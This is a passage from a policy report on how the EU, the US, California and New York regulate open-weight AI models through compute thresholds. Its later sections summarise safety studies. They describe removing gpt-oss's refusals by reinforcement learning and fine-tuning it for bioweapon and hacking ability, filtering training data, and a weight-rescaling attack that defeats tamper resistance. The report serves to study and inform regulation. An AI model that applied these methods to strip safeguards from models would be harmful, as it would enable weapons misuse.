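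For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the line was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Specialised biological tools need roughly 100 times less compute than general models, according to Heim and Koessler, so the general line would have missed them. But they were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology, because data quality matters more there and there is less evidence that more compute reliably brings more ability.

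Hooker's examples suggest that the biological threshold covered some models it should not have and missed others it should have covered. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the threshold amount of compute but did not appear to pose a distinctly new risk. A developer could also avoid the lower biological threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica-120B, a general scientific model, could work with biological sequences, but they were not its main training data, so probably only the general threshold would have applied to it.

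Hooker looked for a justification of the thresholds in the executive order (10^26 FLOP) and the AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and found none. In Heim and Koessler's reading, the American threshold covered only future models, while the European one covered the best existing ones, because the most advanced models in mid-2024 had used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024. The comparison with existing models explains the rough size of the thresholds, but it doesn't show that danger begins at either of them.

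The first number also seems to have influenced later ones. Hooker thinks the order's values probably shaped the European debate, and cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said they had huge "signaling power". 10^26 reappeared in California's vetoed SB 1047, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and Chinese export proposals of 2026.

### How the AI Act treats open models

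The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since that definition is vague, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rough test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The difference matters mostly to small developers. *UberWeb* lists compute estimates for 15 models, nearly all small. All 15 are above the draft threshold, but five, including the smallest version of Llama 3.2, are below the final one.

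The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but many open-source models are exempt from these last two duties. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer must not monetise the model. Llama would probably not qualify at any level of compute because of its licence.

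The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties do not forbid an open release, but some are hard to carry out after one. A company that has published its weights can no longer keep them secret, and it may never hear of an incident on someone else's computer. It therefore has to do most of the useful work before publication.

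A model can enter this category in two ways:

1. **It has "high-impact capabilities".** The Act defines these as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes them when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. **The Commission designates it.** Officials can do this on their own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. They consider criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality and amount of data, training compute, the types of input and output, measured abilities, and the number of business and individual users.

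A developer can rebut the presumption. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" as a standard that moves as models improve. On that reading, the developer of a new model with the abilities of Llama 3.1 405B would have a good case in 2026, since the best models are now far ahead of it. But a model that has fallen behind the best can still help someone do harm, and comparing models with one another does not set a limit on acceptable danger.

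Designation lets the Act cover models like DeepSeek-V3, which perform well but were trained with little compute. It works less well for open-weight models. A developer below the compute line has no duty to notify the Commission, so officials may learn what the model can do only when everyone else does. By the time they designate it, people will already have copies. Users are also hard to count. The Annex presumes a large market impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but someone who downloads weights from a public site may never register with the developer.

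Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model may also take on a developer's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original compute, according to Heim and Koessler. The rule therefore spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it will also rarely cover someone who makes an open model more dangerous. The original developer has to anticipate such changes in its own risk assessment.

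### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that independent evaluations can include access to source code.

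The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, had just simplified the Act's implementation and postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate part of the law. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that developers of systemic-risk models still have additional duties, covering dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also describes a scientific panel of 60 experts and tools for complaints and whistleblowing.

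*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. It also reports an open letter in which three civil-society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Checking compute may take little effort in principle, but a regulator still needs staff and access to records.

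The letter also asked officials to use all their powers, up to removing a model from the market, though people could still use existing copies of an open model.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker mainly objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. In two years, the best models with under 13 billion parameters raised their average score on a public leaderboard from 38.59% to 77.15%.

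This supports NTIA's warning against relying on a model's size, but size differs from compute, since training a small model can take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough text. In *UberWeb*'s estimates, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while Trinity Large, with 400 billion in total and 13 billion active, took 1.3 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are better evidence for Hooker's case, because the one trained with less compute did better.

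Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict where a dangerous ability will appear. The "scaling laws" behind compute thresholds predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but particular abilities often improve irregularly. Researchers also frequently fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. These problems seriously weaken the claim that danger begins at 10^25, but they matter less if regulators use the threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely.

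Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. They argue that regulators should use a threshold to find the models worth examining, then use evaluations to decide which safety measures those models need. If a model proves harmless, the developer should be able to drop the precautions. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller assessment. They think the executive order and the AI Act both broadly follow this pattern, and they say that Hooker misdescribes both.

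If the compute threshold is only a filter for deciding which models to test, an arbitrary figure is tolerable when it covers too many models. A developer wrongly covered has to spend money on tests and make its case, but it can still release the model. An arbitrary figure is much harder to defend when it covers too few, because models below the threshold never reach the tests. Officials can correct that mistake after a closed model is released, but they may be too late with an open one, so missing an open model does the most lasting damage.

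Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives a reason to accept that a compute threshold will miss some models. The most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. Compute is therefore a sensible way to choose which models to watch for early warning, much as NTIA wanted to use closed models. A threshold is less useful for regulating open models that reach the same ability later, because that ability may require much less compute by then.

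Hooker also objects that a compute threshold treats two models alike if they used the same compute, even when only one has had safety training. This objection carries less weight for open models. Safety training makes a real difference to the risk from closed models, but anyone can fine-tune an open model's weights to remove the safeguards, so a regulator has good reason to treat open models similarly whether or not they have had it.

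### How models get under the line

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, and a model with that ability would be well below the European threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds encourage this reduction by rewarding developers who use less compute. Chinese companies already have a strong incentive to economise because American export controls limit their access to chips. Heim and Koessler answer that gradual improvement in algorithms is ordinary progress, not evasion. That is fair to the developers, but their models would still fall below the threshold.

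Distillation is a quicker route. A developer trains a "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model, so the student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. For V3, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to produce training examples in mathematics, coding and logic, then filtered them for quality. DeepSeek says this notably improved V3's reasoning. V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, and all the training that followed the main run and an extension to longer texts took 5,000 of them, or about 0.2%.

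A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the rules, is meant to allow for this by stating that the compute total should include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. But generating the data takes far less compute than training the teacher model that writes it. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples. If a teacher with 37 billion active parameters had generated 10,000 tokens for each example, at two operations per parameter per token, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 0.03% of V3's main training run. If the developer had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the share would still be only about 0.3%.

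Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could use a teacher model to train a nearly equal student model with less than 10^25 FLOP. The law firm adds that this may not let the company escape the AI Act, because officials can also use benchmarks and other technical tools to identify high-impact capabilities. The Commission would then be relying on a capability test rather than the compute figure.

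Reasoning at run time weakens the link further. A model that writes out many intermediate steps, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can solve harder problems with the same weights. A 500-token answer from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes roughly 4 × 10^13 FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 100 times as much. None of this compute counts toward the training total. Hooker cites an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

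Heim and Koessler expected such gains to have limits. They thought a smaller model was unlikely to overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because larger models benefit from the same techniques. They therefore advised regulators to count only the main training run and allow a roughly tenfold safety margin. Their argument is about how models compare with one another, but a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability also needs to know whether a smaller model has reached it, even if a larger one is still ahead.

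Later work treats these techniques as gaps in the law. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, still regard compute as a simple though imprecise way to select models for more scrutiny, but they class distillation and heavy use of compute at run time as loopholes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the same problems and adds fine-tuning, because it takes so little compute. Run-time compute is a particular problem for open weights because users decide how much to use. A developer may test a model with a modest amount of run-time compute and publish it, and a well-funded user can then run it for far longer on each problem.

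### Which way to move the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, which it can do without a new law. There are good reasons to move it in either direction. As algorithms improve, officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability. But computing also gets cheaper, so even a fixed threshold covers more developers each year, including small ones that can least afford the paperwork.

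Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median for models above 10^26 was 81. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a few models in the EU that had passed 10^25. If the threshold selects well over a hundred models, the AI Office may not be able to examine them all properly.

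Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, including tests for the specific dangers that worried them. This would keep the workload manageable and tie the threshold more closely to risk. But developers could not be sure in advance whether their models would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors released. Regulators would also select the same share of models each year, regardless of how many were dangerous.

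Heim and Koessler mention a simpler relative rule, which would set the line at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. They estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a record-setting model would drop below the line after about 20 months. Its developer could then publish the weights without the extra duties, although the model would be just as capable. Whether that was safe would depend on how much defences had improved by then.

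Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, both models in the table above would fall below it. A developer that published a model of either size under a qualifying licence would then have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, unless the Commission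 designated the model.

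## 2024 to 2025: a vetoed bill and rules that spared open weights

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went further than Biden's executive order or the AI Act. It would have barred developers from releasing a model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The American rules that followed in 2025 either exempted open weights or mainly required their developers to disclose more.

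### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) set two tests for a "covered model", and a model had to meet both. Its training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was stricter. The cost test would also have covered fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

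These tests left out universities, most start-ups and every open model then known. Llama 3.1 405B had used less than 40% of the required compute. Under these tests, the state also could not cover a capable model that was cheap to train, however low the agency set the compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The bill called other copies "covered model derivatives", and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for them. The definition literally covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting slip because it would leave out nearly all the altered copies people make. Either way, the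 developer's tests would have had to account for later changes, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

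The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

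### Could an open-weight developer comply?

The shutdown duty drew the most attention. An early draft of the California bill required developers to be able to shut down "the covered model", which none could do with copies on other people's computers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker might be able to switch it off. The final text limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the models that open-source developers downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

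This answered the objection about shutdown, but Meta and other critics also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The developer of a closed model could have cited its filters and monitoring as reasons the remaining risk was acceptable, but the developer of an open model would have had to judge the model roughly as if its safeguards were already gone.

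A developer could therefore have published a model's weights if the model could not help cause a critical harm, or added nothing to what people could find elsewhere. If the model could give serious help with a weapon, the developer probably could not have published them lawfully. This restriction would have applied only to the releases that the misuse argument is about, though critics called it a ban on open models.

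The critics had a stronger case when they complained of uncertainty. The bill did not define an "unreasonable risk", and a developer would have had to predict what strangers might do with its weights for years after release, using methods not yet invented. When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its precautions with those for similarly powerful models. A company that published weights might look careless beside one that monitored every user, even if both models were harmless.

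Wiener accepted several amendments. To escape the main duties, a developer at first had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, but a later draft required "reasonable assurance" that there was none. The final bill required only reasonable care. A late amendment set the $10 million minimum, which was meant to protect start-ups that fine-tuned open models. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent* describes how lawmakers dropped a proposed new state agency in favour of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing one. They reserved one seat for the open-source community. The changes reduced developers' legal risk but could not make an open model's safeguards last.

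Supporters thought the resulting bill was mild. Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get", and stressed that it imposed no requirements below the cost limits except on companies renting out very large computing clusters.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom did not mention open models in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected mainly that the bill chose models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might be at least as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, but he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

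The first objection, that a compute threshold does not track risk, is fair. But it is a reason to add dangerous small models to the law, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. The second objection makes sense for software that a company installs in a hospital or a bank, but it is hard to apply to open weights because the developer does not know where people will use them. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes a statement in which Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

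### The AI Diffusion Rule, step by step

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on model weights. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarises them. The part on weights, known with the rest as the AI Diffusion Rule, worked as follows:

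1. **Closed weights above the line needed a licence.** The line was 10^26 operations, and the requirement applied to exports to every country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allied countries.
2. **The control extended to foreign models.** It covered closed weights that a company had trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.
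3. **Companies from the United States and those allies had an exception.** They could hold the weights without a licence in most of the world if they met strict security conditions.
4. **Published weights were free of control.** Any developer could put a model's weights online, however much compute it had used.
5. **Closed models built on published ones were also free, up to a limit.** According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control applied if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gave the limits as 10^25 and 10%.
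6. **Closed models weaker than the best open one were free.** This held even if they were above 10^26.

If someone published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence, but one trained with 3 × 10^26 still would. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the threshold would thus rise with the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to harm the United States would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a stronger one.

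That reasoning is sound if the comparison is accurate, but the rule compared models by training compute. WilmerHale understood "less powerful" to mean trained with fewer operations. On that reading, an efficient open model such as DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would not have freed from control any closed model trained with more than 10^26, even one it could outperform. Perkins Coie took the clause to refer to the fewest operations needed to match the best open model's performance. BIS would then have had to estimate a figure that no developer could look up.

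### Was the exemption inconsistent?

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) treated closed and published weights differently. A company using the exception in step 3 had to meet security conditions that included server areas without windows, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. These conditions did not prevent the "intentional publication" of weights. A developer could therefore need a licence to send a file to one foreign customer but not to publish it worldwide.

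The dangers BIS described do not explain why its rule controlled closed weights but exempted open ones. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. Such people could get an open model more easily than a stolen closed one, so if the two had the same abilities, the rule would have controlled the one that was harder to get.

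In January 2025, BIS believed that no closed model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations, and King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) reported no known open model above it. Closed models had usually been more advanced, so a foreign government looking for the strongest American system would try to obtain a closed one. BIS judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. NTIA had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. Export law also did not apply to published technology, so a different choice would have been legally difficult.

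The exemption was defensible for the models of early 2025 but much weaker as a lasting rule. BIS did not tie it to any test of ability, so the first open model to cross 10^26 would have been exempt whatever it could do. Officials could have ended the exemption after a dangerous release, but people would already have had the weights. Requiring tests of the largest models before publication would have given officials some warning. BIS published its criterion and its reasons, so critics could fault this rule for treating like cases differently but not for secrecy.

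The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). It also promised a replacement. Open weights had little to do with the decision, which the Trump administration justified by citing the burden on American companies and the offence to countries outside the favoured group.

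### DeepSeek-R1 and the AI Action Plan

One week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It was about as good at mathematics and coding as OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, and its licence allowed almost any use. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, whose training compute was far below the 10^26 threshold. It also distilled R1 into smaller open models based on Llama and on Qwen, a Chinese model family. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

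R1 changed the argument over open weights mainly by making China's progress obvious. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, had estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. R1 narrowed that gap, though Özcan and colleagues add that Meta's Llama 4 then fell short of expectations. People worried about misuse saw R1 as evidence that dangerous abilities would reach open models quickly, while supporters of open weights took it to show that an American restriction would leave users with Chinese models and do little to reduce the danger.

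Both conclusions can be true. The second is an argument against the United States acting alone. It is strongest when the foreign model is as capable as the one an American company wants to publish, and weak when the American model is well ahead of every open rival. R1 also put commercial pressure on American companies. Within days of its release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss.

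The Trump administration made the competitive argument official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan cites the benefits of open models for start-ups, academic researchers and organisations with sensitive data. It adds that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, so the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". It leaves developers to decide whether to publish weights.

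The plan's practical measures were modest. It proposed to give researchers and start-ups better access to computing, and to have NTIA help smaller businesses adopt open models. It did not require developers to pass a test before publishing a model. The government was to evaluate the most advanced American models for cyber and weapons risks, and to study Chinese ones. The plan did not specify what officials should do if an open model failed such an evaluation, although NTIA had wanted them to prepare thresholds and responses in advance.

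### California and New York turn to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on new rules. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control but, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to keep that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

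SB 53 reuses the 10^26 compute threshold but drops the $100 million cost test. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model at release, including its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

The law's heavier duties apply only to developers that also exceed a revenue threshold, which was $100 million a year in the draft before the Assembly committee and $500 million in the final law. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

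The law treats letting others copy or modify a model as a form of deployment, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as other releases. It does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. Large developers set their own limits, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if they break them. For example, if a company's framework rules out publishing weights above a certain level of biological ability, the company must follow that rule or openly change the framework. A company can make compliance easier by promising less, but outsiders can see what it promised.

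These duties are much easier for an open-weight developer to meet than SB 1047's. A developer can write a framework, test a model and publish the results before anyone downloads the weights. Incident reporting will be less complete, as under the AI Act, because a developer can report only the incidents it discovers.

New York's RAISE Act began as a limit on releasing models and became a disclosure law. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and amendments in 2026 removed the prohibition. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates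 an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

With the prohibition gone, it matters much less whether 10^26 is the right threshold. A company wrongly covered has to publish documents and report incidents, but it can still release its model. The threshold still determines which companies must publish, and a model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3 would be exempt in both states, however capable it was.

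## 2025 to 2026: what tests show about open models and their lag

California's SB 53 relies on large developers to test their own models and publish summaries of the results. A common test counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, records that the company's first open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure describes the model as released. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so a regulator also needs to know what the model can do without them.

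### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

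The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. In this method, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so the researchers gave high scores to answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version practised searching the web and learned from specialist questions and laboratory protocols to which another model had added mistakes.

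Wallace and colleagues tested whether the altered gpt-oss reached "High" capability, which in biology is OpenAI's term for a model that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below that level, and for biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. To see how much the release would add to existing open models, they also ran the biology tests on DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

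On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the strongest open model in biology. But without web access, gpt-oss as released had an open rival at or near its score on most of the tests.

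The hacking version gained little from its training on 264 exercises from security competitions. It still scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the hacking version's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

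According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion and the small difference from existing open models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. The finding about the High level is less secure because it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3, and by July 2025 the company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A real attack could also be stronger than the one OpenAI tested, because the training sets were small, the software tools were simple, and nobody restored the biology documents that OpenAI had left out of the original training. "Worst case" means the worst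 that OpenAI's team achieved with the methods of mid-2025, and people can apply later methods to the same weights.

Even so, this is much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to cover malicious fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

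OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, to limit the model's knowledge of biology. This had no clear effect. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more strictly. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology, and their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

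The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions on subjects close to weapons work, such as the genetic engineering of viruses. The models trained on filtered text scored much lower on these questions and no worse on unrelated tests.

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles did not affect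 the filtered models' scores.

But 10,000 steps is not very many, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so an attacker who can run a few hundred steps can probably run thousands. Good data may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

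Filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge by putting a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

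Filtering also seems to suit facts better than behaviour. Models trained on data with toxic text filtered out did not consistently resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. If so, it is probably a poor way to prevent hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill.

### A challenge to the filtering result

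Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the filtered models' resistance to tampering may come from the particular values of their weights and have little to do with what the models know.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the query and key weights in the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The models' answers stayed the same, but the same fine-tuning now changed them faster or slower. Query and key weights are multiplied together, and they help determine how strongly each word in a text affects the processing of another. Multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number leaves their product unchanged, but it alters how much a later adjustment to either weight changes that product. For example, 4 × 6 and 32 × 0.75 both equal 24, but adding 0.1 to the second number raises the result by 0.4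 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

They fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on questions from the WMDP biology set, with three runs per version. These were the average scores:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

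Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions, and slowing the unfiltered model made it look at least as resistant as the filtered one on new questions. An attacker can rescale the model in a single pass through the weights, without any data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance against an attacker who does this.

On new questions, rescaling closed only about three-fifths of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining gap may be real or noise, since there were only three runs, with a spread of about five points. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. But Rosati and colleagues also prove mathematically, independently of these runs, that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. A developer who shows that it removed the dangerous text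 has therefore not proved that the model will resist tampering.

Filtering pretraining data may still be the best safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as the most tamper-resistant method so far. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made protein models worse at virus-related tasks, and the effect was greater in larger models. But the paper still calls protecting open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

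### Measuring the lag

Without durable safeguards, the danger of an open release depends largely on what the model can do and how long defenders have had to prepare. Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department's standards agency, publish regular measurements.

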